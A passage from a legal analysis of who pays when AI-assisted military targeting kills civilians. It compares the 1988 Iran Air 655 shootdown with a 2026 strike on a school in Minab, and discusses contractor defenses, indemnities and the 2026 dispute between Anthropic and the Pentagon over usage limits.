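The most serious objection is that powerful states will not agree to this. Crootof replies that states already create special bodies to handle mass claims, such as the planned claims commission for Ukraine, and that a permanent system would also help victims who attract less political sympathy. Two other precedents are encouraging. Under a 1972 treaty, states accept liability for damage on the ground when their satellites crash, even if they were not at fault. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, a United Nations commission paid about $52 billion on 1.5 million claims, including claims for harm from either side's military operations. But Iraq paid because it had lost the war, and none of these precedents suggests that a major military power would volunteer to pay for its own lawful strikes.

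Payment might also turn killing civilians into an ordinary expense. At a hypothetical $1 million per death, the strike in the running example would cost $100 million, or about 0.01 percent of a $1 trillion military budget. Crootof expects liability to give states an incentive to reduce civilian harm, and she keeps criminal punishment for those who attack civilians deliberately. The money alone would probably not change how a rich country fights. Repeated claims linked to one unit or piece of software might do more, because officials could see where the mistakes were coming from.

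An enemy could also place civilians near military targets to increase the compensation the attacker owes. Giving the attacker a legal defense in such cases would discourage this, but it would also leave those civilians unpaid for something their own side did. Paying them in full and dividing the cost between the two states would be fairer.

Abraham, replying to Crootof in the Virginia Journal of International Law Online, criticizes her for adopting tort concepts without adapting them to war. The criticism has some force because domestic tort law assumes that people should generally avoid injuring each other, while the law of armed conflict permits attacks that will foreseeably kill some civilians. Concepts such as fault and reasonable care therefore need adapting. But this is a stronger argument against a negligence standard than against strict liability, which requires payment without condemning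 the attack.

Hathaway and Squires (2026), in *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians*, agree with Crootof that states often owe nothing for lawful harm, and add that civilians often go unpaid even after unlawful attacks. They propose their own compensation system instead of her solution.

Under Crootof's proposal, the state would pay the families, so an AI vendor would bear part of the cost only if the state could recover money from it.

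## Two strikes worked through: Iran Air Flight 655 and the Minab school

In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, and in February 2026 at least one American missile hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. After each strike, people asked whether a computer system or its users were to blame. The passengers' families lost in court, but many received money after Iran sued the United States. The Minab families have a weaker route to compensation, although the military's mistake there looks much harder to excuse.

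### The Vincennes and its computer

In July 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, the US Navy was protecting oil tankers in the Persian Gulf. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the cruiser USS *Vincennes* sent a helicopter to investigate Iranian gunboats, which allegedly fired on the helicopter. The ship then entered Iranian waters and attacked the gunboats. Minutes later, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. The *Vincennes* crew mistook the Airbus for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

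The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft and displayed them to the crew, but accounts of its part in the mistake differ. Crootof writes that Aegis marked the airliner with a fighter's icon, and that the crew deferred to the icon although a fighter is only half the size of a passenger plane. She considers automation bias a primary cause. The Navy's investigators concluded instead that Aegis had worked as designed and that sailors under stress had distorted what it displayed. AeroXplorer's *Mixed Signals* notes that Aegis recorded the plane as climbing, but sailors reported that it was descending toward the ship.

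A product claim would resemble the running example if Aegis generated a false label. If its data were correct, the families would have to argue that the display was badly designed. That argument would have had some support, because Aegis showed altitude as a number and sailors had to work out for themselves whether it was rising or falling.

### Why the passengers' families lost in court

The families of four passengers sued the United States and 12 contractors. In *Nejad v. United States* (1989), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California treated the dispute as a political question. The families said they were challenging only the careless way the Navy had carried out the president's orders, but the judge replied that courts have no standards for deciding whether sailors took reasonable care in combat.

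Three years later, in *Koohi*, the Ninth Circuit ruled against a different group of relatives, but it disagreed and held that courts could review the Navy's wartime actions. It pointed out that in 1900 the Supreme Court had reviewed the Navy's wartime seizure of two Spanish fishing boats. The relatives were also asking only for money, so a judge would not have to tell the Navy how to operate.

Their claim against the government failed because of the combatant-activities exception. The exception applies in a "time of war", which the judges held exists when the executive deliberately engages American forces in an organized series of significant clashes with another country's military. They thought Congress had three reasons for the exception. It did not want soldiers to hesitate in battle for fear of a lawsuit. It would have seen little sense in compensating a few victims of carelessness when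 war deliberately harms many others. And few Americans would want to punish servicemen for what they did to protect their own lives.

The families had also sued under the Public Vessels Act, which allows claims over damage caused by government ships and contains no exception for combat. The judges read an exception into the act because most cases about naval vessels fall under it, and without it the government would have lost much of the protection Congress intended for naval combat.

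The makers of Aegis had no sovereign immunity, and the families accused them of design defects that contributed to the misidentification. The court never examined the design because it held that federal law displaced the claims. During combat, it said, nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people against whom the military directs force. The judges reasoned that if the Navy owed the passengers no such duty, neither did the companies that armed its ship. They added that the plane had left a partly military airport, flown near a combat zone and not identified itself to the Vincennes as civilian.

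### Whether the ruling for the makers would survive *Hencely*

The Supreme Court did not mention *Koohi* in *Hencely*, so later courts will have to decide whether the two decisions are consistent. The test is whether the challenged action was the military's own.

The makers could point out that the Navy's own sailors decided to fire, the fact Judge Garland had used to distinguish *Koohi*. But the families were suing over a design that engineers had completed long before the ship reached the Gulf, and the *Koohi* judges never asked whether the Navy had chosen the features in dispute.

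The three reasons for the combat exception are also much less convincing when applied to a manufacturer. Congress may not want a captain to worry about lawsuits while a plane approaches, but an engineer designing a screen has time to be careful, and a better screen would have helped the captain.

*Koohi*'s broad rule that suppliers owe no duty to the military's targets therefore probably conflicts with *Hencely*. The makers of Aegis might well win anyway, because the Navy had commissioned a specialized weapon system and they could try to prove under *Boyle* that officials had approved the display.

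The families also relied on the Death on the High Seas Act, a federal statute covering deaths at sea, and the Ninth Circuit had already held that contractors' protection could defeat claims under it. *Hencely* concerned state law, so it does not directly overrule that holding. Still, if judges may not block state tort claims without a good legal basis, it is hard to see why they should have more freedom to block claims that Congress created.

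For now, *Koohi* remains useful to vendors in California and the other western states in the Ninth Circuit. Judges there must follow it unless they find it clearly irreconcilable with a later Supreme Court decision.

### Iran's case and the 1996 settlement

Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice on May 17, 1989, according to Iran's memorial. The shootdown was attributable to the United States because a warship's crew acts for its state, so the dispute was about whether the United States had done anything wrong. The United States said that it had acted in self-defense and that Iran was ultimately responsible. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had called Iran's actions "the proximate cause of this accident" in a review that US Deadly Events' *USS Vincennes missile cruiser shoots down Iran Air 655* quotes.

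The International Court of Justice never ruled on any of this. The United States filed preliminary objections in March 1991, according to the court's case page for *Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988*. The two countries settled on February 9, 1996, before the court held a hearing on those objections.

Under the International Court of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, the United States agreed to pay $131.8 million, including $61.8 million for the heirs of 248 Iranian victims. In return, Iran gave up its claims over the incident. The agreement describes the shootdown as a "terrible human tragedy" and records America's "deep regret", but it contains no admission of a legal breach and states that it sets no legal precedent.

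The Spokesman-Review reported that families would receive $300,000 for a victim who earned wages and $150,000 for one who did not. The average is about $249,000. If every payment was at one of those two rates, the total corresponds to exactly 164 wage earners and 84 others.

American officials said the remaining $70 million settled Iranian banking claims and would go into accounts used to pay private American claims against Iran and Iran's costs at a claims tribunal. Iran's news agency reported that $30 million of the settlement was for the lost airliner, but the Americans denied this.

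The settlement did not cover the other 42 people on board. Foreign governments whose citizens died had also asked for compensation, according to *Availability of the Judgment Fund for Settlements With Foreign Countries*, a US government legal opinion. The president had offered payments to victims' families on humanitarian grounds, without accepting legal liability.

The makers of Aegis were not parties to the settlement and owed nothing under it. Unlike the lawsuits, the settlement depended on the Iranian families' own government, which could bring a claim and was willing to pursue it for almost seven years.

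### The school in Minab

The Shajarah Tayyebeh school stood next to a naval base belonging to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The school building had once been part of the base. Just Security describes how Iran fenced the building off, removed watchtowers and opened three public entrances between 2013 and 2016. The school had a sports field and blue and pink walls, and its online presence went back years.

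The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still labeled the building as part of the base. Officers at US Central Command reportedly used the DIA's data to set coordinates without checking whether it was current. The strike was on the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, while between 170 and 264 students were at school. Most were girls aged 7 to 12.

Just Security reports three missile strikes. After the first, the principal reportedly moved students into a prayer room and called their parents to collect them, and the second strike hit that room. But *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by the radio station 95.5 WSB, says the number of missiles is still unknown and there is no complete list of the dead.

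Albergotti gives a death toll of more than 150 for the Minab school strike, Just Security at least 165, Klare more than 170 and Crootof at least 175. Most of the dead were children.

The evidence that the missile was American is strong. Experts identified fragments consistent with a Tomahawk cruise missile, and video shows a Tomahawk hitting the neighboring base that day. No other country in the war is known to have Tomahawks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in March a US official and another person familiar with the targeting confirmed that an initial investigation pointed to an American strike. The probable cause was an intelligence error on the target list.

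### Whether AI contributed

The military used AI in the campaign. Klare reports that, according to senior officials, Maven helped identify priority targets and choose weapons. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* that the military was using Claude extensively in Iran, but that Claude did not draw up target lists. The source has a stake in whether it did. Even so, Claude's use elsewhere in the campaign is not evidence that it was involved in the school strike.

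The better evidence points to older records and the people who maintained them. Albergotti's sources, including former military officials, said the base would have been on a list Central Command compiled over decades. They blamed analysts for missing both changes in satellite images and public information about the school. Officials also told reporters that an AI error was unlikely, although investigators were examining the possibility.

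The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes later reporting, adds that the military missed a note identifying a target as a school. It also describes flaws in the DIA's target databases and a delayed move to a newer one. A missed note would make the mistake harder to excuse, because the military would already have had the right information. If the note was in a file that Maven displayed or a model summarized, investigators also need to know whether the software left it out.

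It is therefore too early to rule out a role for AI. A model could have contributed without choosing the target, for example by repeating the old label in a confidently worded summary. Just Security warns that such a tool might have "laundered" the error by making an old record look like fresh analysis.

### The unpublished investigation

The Pentagon opened a fuller investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that lawmakers publicly demanded the findings on July 13. President Trump had said in June that he had not read the Pentagon's report and did not think the United States was responsible.

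In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to withhold the Minab school report until after the November 3 midterm elections at the earliest. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) says the report had been nearly finished for months. As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have published it.

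The delay has legal as well as political consequences. Without the report, the Minab families have little basis for naming a software company in a complaint, and California's two-year deadline for filing would normally expire at the end of February 2028.

It is unclear whether any family has sued or whether Iran has formally claimed compensation. The United States is unlikely to pay while the administration will not accept responsibility.

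### If the database alone was at fault

A suit against the United States would fail under both the combat and foreign-country exceptions. The war easily meets *Koohi*'s definition of a "time of war", and the foreign-country exception applies because the children died in Iran, regardless of where the DIA was careless.

The families would have no serious claim against a developer whose model had no part in the error. Palantir, which integrated Maven, would probably also win, because the government created the label, kept it for a decade and failed to check it.

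The families' best argument would be that the DIA's record had a date or a note about the school and Maven hid it. They could also argue that an automatic comparison with public maps, which some targeting experts now want, would have been a safer design. That argument is weaker because it would make the integrator responsible for checking the government's intelligence as well as displaying it.

Palantir's contractor defense would depend on which part of the software failed. Maven runs on Gotham, a platform the company also sells to police forces and businesses. Palantir could more easily show that officials had approved a screen made specially for targeting than that they had approved a feature of the commercial product.

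### If a model's analysis contributed

The developer would still be in a good legal position if its model had accurately summarized a file that described the building as military, but in a much worse one if the file included the note about the school and the model left it out. That omission is nearly as dangerous as the invented command post, and the seller of a stock model would probably have no contractor defense.

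Causation might be easier to prove than in many targeting cases. Military experts told Albergotti that the target would have been removed from the list if anyone had identified it as a school. The families could use such testimony to argue that a correct summary would have saved the children. The developer would answer that human reviewers had left the old label in place for years, so they might have missed one more warning too.

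Computer vision could have failed in a different way, by missing changes between old and new satellite images. Reviewers who noticed something odd could have asked for software to compare the images, but Albergotti could not establish whether anyone did. The software's accuracy matters only if someone asked. If it then missed the new walls and entrances, the families might have a claim against the company that supplied it.

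A developer based in California, such as Anthropic, could also cite *Koohi* and argue that it owed no duty to people at a site the military attacked. The families would say that this rule no longer holds after *Hencely*. They could add that a school full of children is very different from an unidentified plane approaching a warship under fire, although the school stood beside a naval base.

The families would want to rely on the other holding in *Koohi*, that courts can hear damages claims over a military mistake. That holding would help them answer a political question defense, at least in the Ninth Circuit. They would still have to overcome the state secrets privilege, because the target file, the image reviews and any saved summaries are likely to be classified.

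### What the United States may owe for Minab

The role of AI makes little difference to the claim between states. The DIA and Central Command are parts of the US government, so their conduct is attributable to the United States whether they relied on a database or a model.

The case for a breach is much stronger for Minab than for Flight 655. The captain of the Vincennes was in a gun battle and had minutes to decide. The Minab target was a fixed building that had been a school for about a decade, and ordinary satellite images showed the changes. Just Security finds this hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. If the missiles arrived separately, investigators should also establish whether anyone could have reassessed the site between them.

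Even the American view of distinction might not help the United States, because a belief based on a record that nobody had updated for ten years may not be reasonable. On the evidence so far, it probably breached its duty to take precautions.

That does not make anyone a war criminal. Just Security argues that a military prosecution for dereliction of duty is more realistic, because it would not require proof that anyone meant to hit a school.

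Iran would have trouble finding a court for its claim. Its 1989 case relied on civil aviation treaties, which do not cover a strike on a school. The friendship treaty it had used in other cases against the United States ended in 2019. Unless the United States agreed to a court or tribunal, Iran would have to negotiate, perhaps as part of a wider settlement.

At the 1996 rates, such a settlement might cost about $26 million, or roughly $55 million in today's money, assuming $150,000 for each of 175 dead. The total would be somewhat higher because some of the dead were teachers and other adults. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since the sum would be trivial for the United States. To pay it, the administration would have to deal with a strike that the president has said he does not think was American.

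| Step | Iran Air Flight 655, 1988 | Minab school, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 290 | Estimates from more than 150 to at least 175 |
| Apparent cause | The crew mistook an airliner for a fighter; accounts of Aegis's role differ | An outdated DIA record that officers did not check; no proof that AI contributed |
| Claim against the US government | Failed because of the combat exception | Would fail under the combat and foreign-country exceptions |
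| Cause of action against the vendor | Design-defect claims, which the court never examined | Weak if the database alone was at fault; negligence or product liability if a model contributed |
| Contractor defense | Succeeded in *Koohi*; the reasoning is doubtful after *Hencely* | Probably unavailable for a stock model's own error; stronger for features officials approved |
| Proof | Never reached trial | The Pentagon's report is apparently unpublished and key files are probably classified |
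| State responsibility | Iran sued, but the case settled before any ruling | Probable breach of the duty to take precautions; no obvious court for Iran's claim |
| Money | $61.8 million for 248 victims' heirs, at $300,000 or $150,000 each, within a $131.8 million settlement | No confirmed payment |

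## How contracts and indemnities move the cost

If the families in the running example won a judgment against a vendor, the vendor would try to pass the cost to another company or to the government. American law makes it very hard to pass the cost to the government, because officials can rarely promise to cover a loss of unknown size. The contracts would also matter at trial, because they record who controlled the model and what each side agreed to check.

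### What a contract can settle

A clause that limits what a vendor owes its customer does not limit what it owes the families, who never agreed to the contract.

In the earlier example of a $200 million judgment against the integrator, suppose the integrator's contract with the developer contains no indemnity and caps the developer's liability at one year's fees, or $5 million. The integrator recovers $5 million and bears the other $195 million. If the families had sued the developer directly, the cap would not have applied, and the developer could have owed far more than it earned from the sale. A careful developer would therefore also ask the integrator for an indemnity, though that is worth only as much as the integrator can pay.

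The military might also seek money from the vendor, for instance after compensating another state for a mistaken strike. The government's standard terms for commercial products have long favored the vendor. The vendor promises that the product is fit for the purpose described in the contract. But once the government has accepted the product, the vendor is not liable for consequential damages, the further losses that a defect leads to, unless an express warranty covers them. A payment to another country over a false summary would very likely count as such a loss.

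These terms do not automatically apply to every AI deal. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) cites reports that many of the recent deals are "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the main federal purchasing rules. In those agreements, the parties negotiate the warranties, caps and dispute procedures themselves.

### Updates, logs and changes to the model

Clauses about how the model is run determine who could have prevented the error and who can prove what happened, so they may affect the families' case more than the financial clauses do.

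A contract's terms on updates can affect who is responsible for a delayed fix. A deployed Claude model does not change by itself, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it, and the Pentagon and cloud companies test each new model before anyone uses it in operations. Suppose a developer offers a version that invents half as many facts, and the military keeps the old one for six months while it tests the replacement. If the contract lets the military decide when to switch, the developer can argue that it offered the fix in time. If the developer installs updates itself, it is responsible for any delay and for any update that makes the model worse.

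The contract should also settle who keeps the logs and who may read them. The version of Claude for national security users recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could see neither the scores nor the prompts. The Intercept reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg News he did not know whether the company's tools had played a part in the Minab school strike. A contract could require the military to save every prompt and answer and let developer staff with security clearances inspect them after a strike. The developer could then use those records to show that its model had worked properly, or the victims' families could use them if it had not.

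The Pentagon wants to modify AI systems itself partly because it has often had to rely on the original manufacturer for repairs and upgrades, as Business Law Today explains. A contract that allows this should require a record of each change, so that investigators can tell whose version failed.

### Why the government can seldom promise to pay

The Anti-Deficiency Act forbids federal officials to commit money that Congress has not appropriated, unless another law allows it. Because an indemnity for mistaken strikes might cost nothing or $500 million, an official who signed one would be promising money that he or she had no power to spend, and a court would not enforce the promise. An official can promise a fixed amount that Congress has already funded, but that is much less useful to a vendor worried about a very large judgment.

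Software companies' ordinary terms can easily conflict with this rule, because they often require the customer to cover claims from its use of the product. Under the government's standard terms, such a clause has no effect against the government if it would violate the act.

Courts are reluctant to find an unwritten government promise to reimburse a contractor. The government compelled chemical companies to make Agent Orange, a herbicide that American forces sprayed in Vietnam, to military specifications. Veterans later sued over illnesses they blamed on it, and the companies settled in 1984 for $180 million. Two of the companies, Hercules and Thompson, asked the government to reimburse their shares, about $22 million, but the courts found no promise to do so.

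In Hercules v. United States (1996), the Supreme Court ruled six to two that the government did not have to reimburse two Agent Orange manufacturers for the costs of veterans' lawsuits. When the government gives a contractor detailed specifications, it implicitly promises that the contractor can do the job by following them. The Court held that this promise does not cover third-party claims. It also doubted that any official had meant to agree to an open-ended indemnity, since the Anti-Deficiency Act would have prohibited it.

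*Hercules* may matter to AI developers because the government had used the Defense Production Act, which lets it require companies to fill defense orders. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. The justices explained in *Hercules* that the act gives companies a defense against some claims but no right to reimbursement if that defense fails.

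When the government pays a contractor's costs plus a fee, the contract usually includes a clause under which the government also covers damages to third parties above the contractor's insurance. This complies with the Anti-Deficiency Act because the government promises only whatever money is available when the claim arises. A developer that sells a software subscription at a fixed price would not normally have this clause.

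### Unusually hazardous risks

The main exception is Public Law 85-804, a 1958 statute that allows the government to cover a contractor's losses from "unusually hazardous" or nuclear risks without a fixed limit. The head of the department normally has to approve the indemnity, and the contract has to define the risk. The standard clause covers deaths and injuries to third parties beyond what insurance pays, but not losses caused by willful misconduct or bad faith by the company's senior managers. Officials have used the statute for rocket propellant and the anthrax vaccine, among other things.

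Even a signed indemnity may not bring quick payment. In 2012 an Oregon jury ordered KBR to pay about $85 million to 12 National Guard soldiers over their exposure to a toxic chemical at a water plant in Iraq. KBR had an indemnity under Public Law 85-804 and sued the government for refusing to honor it. An appeals court later threw out the verdict because the Oregon court lacked jurisdiction over KBR.

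The Pentagon may or may not treat a language model as unusually hazardous. Most familiar examples of such hazards involve explosions, toxic substances or disease. A false summary can lead to as many deaths, and officials could write a definition that covered it. But the developer in the running example sells the same model to banks and hospitals, so it may not want a document calling the model unusually dangerous. The families could also cite that document as evidence that the company knew of the risk.

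The families cannot sue the United States over a strike abroad, but if they won against an indemnified vendor, the United States would pay them through the vendor. That would give officials a strong reason to resist the claim. The standard clause lets the government take control of the defense, and officials might also be more willing to assert the state secrets privilege if they expected the government to pay.

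### Anti-terrorism products

The SAFETY Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the September 11 attacks, protects companies that sell anti-terrorism technology. If the Department of Homeland Security designates a product under the act, the seller's liability for claims arising from a terrorist attack cannot exceed the amount of insurance the department requires it to carry. The seller also does not have to pay punitive damages. If the department also certifies the product, courts presume that the contractor defense applies unless the company misled the department through fraud or willful misconduct.

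The department has granted this status to some AI products, including software that looks for guns in security camera footage. The act would not help a targeting vendor, because it limits claims over acts of terrorism, which must be unlawful and generally must cause harm in the United States. A mistaken American airstrike abroad does not meet that definition, even if the commander thought the building belonged to a terrorist group.

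No AI vendor is publicly known to have an indemnity or SAFETY Act protection for military targeting. The government redacted much of the contracts that The Intercept obtained, so an indemnity could exist without the public knowing.

*Hencely* gives vendors a new reason to ask for an indemnity. David Panzer, a lawyer for government contractors, told Bloomberg Law that companies may want to negotiate for one, and that they will have to raise their prices if no law, insurance policy or contract covers the risk. Insurance may not cover much, since standard liability policies exclude injuries that arise from war. The government could therefore pay for some of the risk through higher prices, even if it never signs an indemnity.

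### When a vendor pays an injured soldier

Under *Stencel* (1977), a vendor without an indemnity cannot sue the government in tort to recover its losses when the injured person is an American soldier.

John Donham, an Air National Guard pilot, suffered permanent injuries when the ejection system in his fighter jet malfunctioned. He sued the United States and Stencel, which had made the system, for $2.5 million. Stencel argued that the government had supplied faulty specifications and components and should therefore reimburse the company for anything it had to pay.

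The Supreme Court refused by seven votes to two. Under the *Feres* rule, Donham could not sue the government himself, but he was entitled to military benefits. The justices treated those benefits as the limit on what the government should pay for a soldier's injury, and paying Stencel would have exceeded it indirectly. They also thought a trial would damage discipline just as much whether the soldier or the company sued, since either case would require soldiers to testify about each other's decisions.

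*Stencel* would not prevent an AI vendor from enforcing a valid indemnity in its contract, because that claim would rest on the government's promise.

The decision also does not cover foreign civilians. But a vendor that had to pay them probably could not recover the money from the government either, because its claim would arise from the same combat in the same foreign country.

### "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

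In 2026 the Pentagon and its AI suppliers argued publicly about usage limits, the clauses that restrict what a customer may do with a product. On January 9, Hegseth issued a strategy memo requiring every Pentagon contract for AI services to include "any lawful use" language within 180 days. He also told the department to use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Tillipman reads this as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms.

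Anthropic agreed to drop most of its existing contractual limits but kept the two that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, Hegseth gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses.

Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and the company challenged the designations in two courts.

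In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also held that Anthropic was not a supply chain risk under one of the statutes, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". Her ruling blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). She accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier.

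The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on September 25 by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail. The second statute covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. Judge Katsas, writing for the majority, held that this does not require a bad motive. He also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

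Judge Henderson thought the statute covered only subversive and deceptive acts, so a company that openly enforced its contract was not a supply chain risk. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or face the same designation. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar argument, though CCIA is a technology industry group that supported Anthropic in the case.

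Henderson's concern is reasonable. A vendor that asks for a limit on targeting now has to consider whether officials will treat the limit as a security risk.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted on November 20 that the court would probably agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

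Anthropic's two limits would not have prevented the strike in the running example, because the people inside the building were not Americans under surveillance and a commander approved the attack. Summarizing intelligence was a permitted use of Claude throughout the dispute.

### What the other developers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's statement about Anthropic. It lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", consistent with operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. OpenAI also says it will not supply models without safety training or install them on devices in the field, where they might guide autonomous weapons.

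OpenAI told The Intercept that the signed agreement prohibits mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and "high-stakes automated decisions". Tillipman points out that much of the published language defines these limits by existing laws and Pentagon policies. The Pentagon therefore usually interprets the limits first, and a company that disagrees may have to wait months or years for a ruling.

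The contract's limit on automated decisions could be relevant to a mistaken strike. If an analyst approved hundreds of summaries without opening any reports, the families might argue that the process was effectively automated. OpenAI would answer that a person still made each decision. The families could not enforce the limit, because they are not parties to the contract, but they could cite it to show that the company had foreseen the danger.

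The Pentagon later announced classified-network deals with several more companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. DW noted that Anthropic was left out. The announcement described the permitted use as "lawful operational use". The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals* presumes that the other companies accepted the same usage terms as OpenAI, but their full contracts are not public.

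| Developer | Known limits on use | Known control over the running model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before its exclusion | No mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | Could not view prompts or change or shut down the model |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes, with stated limits on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions | Runs the model in the cloud, updates its own safety filters and provides engineers |
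| Google | "Lawful operational use" | Classified-network terms not public |

The best evidence about the contracts comes from more than 400 pages that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit and described on September 8, 2026. They concern agreements that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million, to build prototypes for the military. Besides delivering software, the companies agreed to brief officials on their models' performance, run simulated exercises with them and advise on the Pentagon's AI strategy. In return, the companies could receive briefings on military missions and threats.

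These exchanges could weaken a developer's claim that it knew nothing about how the military would use its model. If officials had told the developer that analysts would use the model to summarize reports on possible targets, it could hardly call that use unforeseeable.

A February 27 amendment allows OpenAI's engineers to work with combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations around the world. It also contains a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. The released Google and xAI documents have no such section, but the government had not yet produced those companies' contracts for classified networks.

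The request for "minimal refusal rates" appears in a version of OpenAI's contract labeled P00003. On February 6, OpenAI and the government signed a separate document agreeing to a version with that number. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and a Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the version containing the request was the signed one. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI says that version was an early draft and the signed contract does not contain the phrase.

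The signed version of the contract would be crucial in a lawsuit, because a change that the government ordered can support the contractor defense. A company cannot claim such an order if it appeared only in a draft that the company rejected.

### How control affects responsibility

A developer that accepts "any lawful use" gives up control over its customer's choices, so it should bear less responsibility for them. If the families argued that the developer should have stopped the military from using the model in targeting, it could answer that it had no right to interfere. Anthropic could have added that it had no technical means of interfering. Judge Lin found that Anthropic's limits were purely contractual and that it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude.

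This answer does not help against a claim that the model was badly designed, because the developer still controlled the training that made the model likely to invent a command post. Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch", but the D.C. Circuit majority similarly reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behavior by training each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old ones. Judge Lin's findings were about control over a model already in use, so families could rely on the developer's control over new versions without disputing them.

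A developer that agrees to allow every lawful use of its model also has a much harder time arguing that the military misused it, because relying on the model's summary without checking it is not necessarily illegal.

A developer that keeps control over how its system is used takes on duties. Under the Restatement of Torts, a company that undertakes to protect other people on a customer's behalf can be liable if it does so carelessly and people are harmed because the customer relied on it. If the military relied on OpenAI's filters to catch prohibited uses, and OpenAI carelessly let a filter fail, victims of a prohibited use would have a good argument that the company owed them a duty.

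That duty should extend only as far as the company's promise. A filter that screens for domestic surveillance does not make OpenAI responsible for checking whether a foreign building is a command post. Stationing an engineer with the targeting staff could create a wider duty, especially if the engineer had agreed to monitor the quality of the summaries and saw analysts accepting them unread.

The strongest form of control would be a right to approve particular operations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told officials to call the company in real time if they wanted an exception to one of its limits. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. A company that took such a call and approved a strike could hardly claim afterward that the decision was the military's alone.

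Vendors may also have less power to withdraw than their contracts suggest. Under ordinary federal contracts, a company usually has to keep working during a dispute and could be in breach if it stops, according to Business Law Today. "Other transaction" agreements need not contain that rule. Even so, Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic had told the military to stop using it before a replacement was ready.

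This gives a vendor a partial answer if the families ask why it kept supplying a model after learning that analysts were skipping their checks. It could say it had no right to stop. But it could still have warned officials in writing, and a jury would probably want to see the warning.

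## Whether developers keep a reason to invest in safety

The threat of lawsuits gives an AI vendor only a weak reason to prevent mistaken strikes on foreign civilians, because the victims' families will rarely win. The desire to keep customers may be a stronger motive, but there is little evidence that militaries stop buying from a company whose product contributes to a deadly mistake. The Pentagon's best-known break with an AI developer, Anthropic, was over limits on use, not errors.

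### The argument against protecting vendors

As Justice Brennan argued in *Boyle*, companies that have to pay for injuries have a reason to prevent them. If the law protects a company from liability, others bear the harm and the company has less reason to be careful, a problem economists call moral hazard.

Schooner and Siuda-Pfeffer (2006) used this argument in *Post-Katrina Reconstruction Liability* against a bill that would have protected companies clearing up after Hurricane Katrina from liability. They thought the law should place a risk on whoever can best understand, avoid, insure against or bear it. The bill would have placed it on residents and relief workers, who could do very little about it. Civilians in a building that a model has mislabeled can do even less, because they do not know the model exists.

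Crootof writes that in war, taxpayers, American troops and foreign civilians bear the consequences of defective products. *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (Sullivan, 2026) contrasts military AI with medicine, where doctors are slow to adopt new AI tools because they can be liable for harm from tools that are not yet part of standard practice. Secrecy also makes military errors harder to notice. The public may never hear about it when a model on a classified network produces a false command post, whereas a judge finds out when a chatbot produces a false legal citation.

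### The argument for protecting them

A developer can't easily judge how accurate a targeting tool needs to be, because it doesn't know how urgent a strike is, what other intelligence the commander has, or what will happen to friendly troops if the commander waits. A model that marks every second sentence as doubtful might impress a jury but be useless in combat. If juries second-guessed these tradeoffs, vendors would start designing tools to look good in court. *Boyle* protects officials' choices about military equipment for much the same reason.

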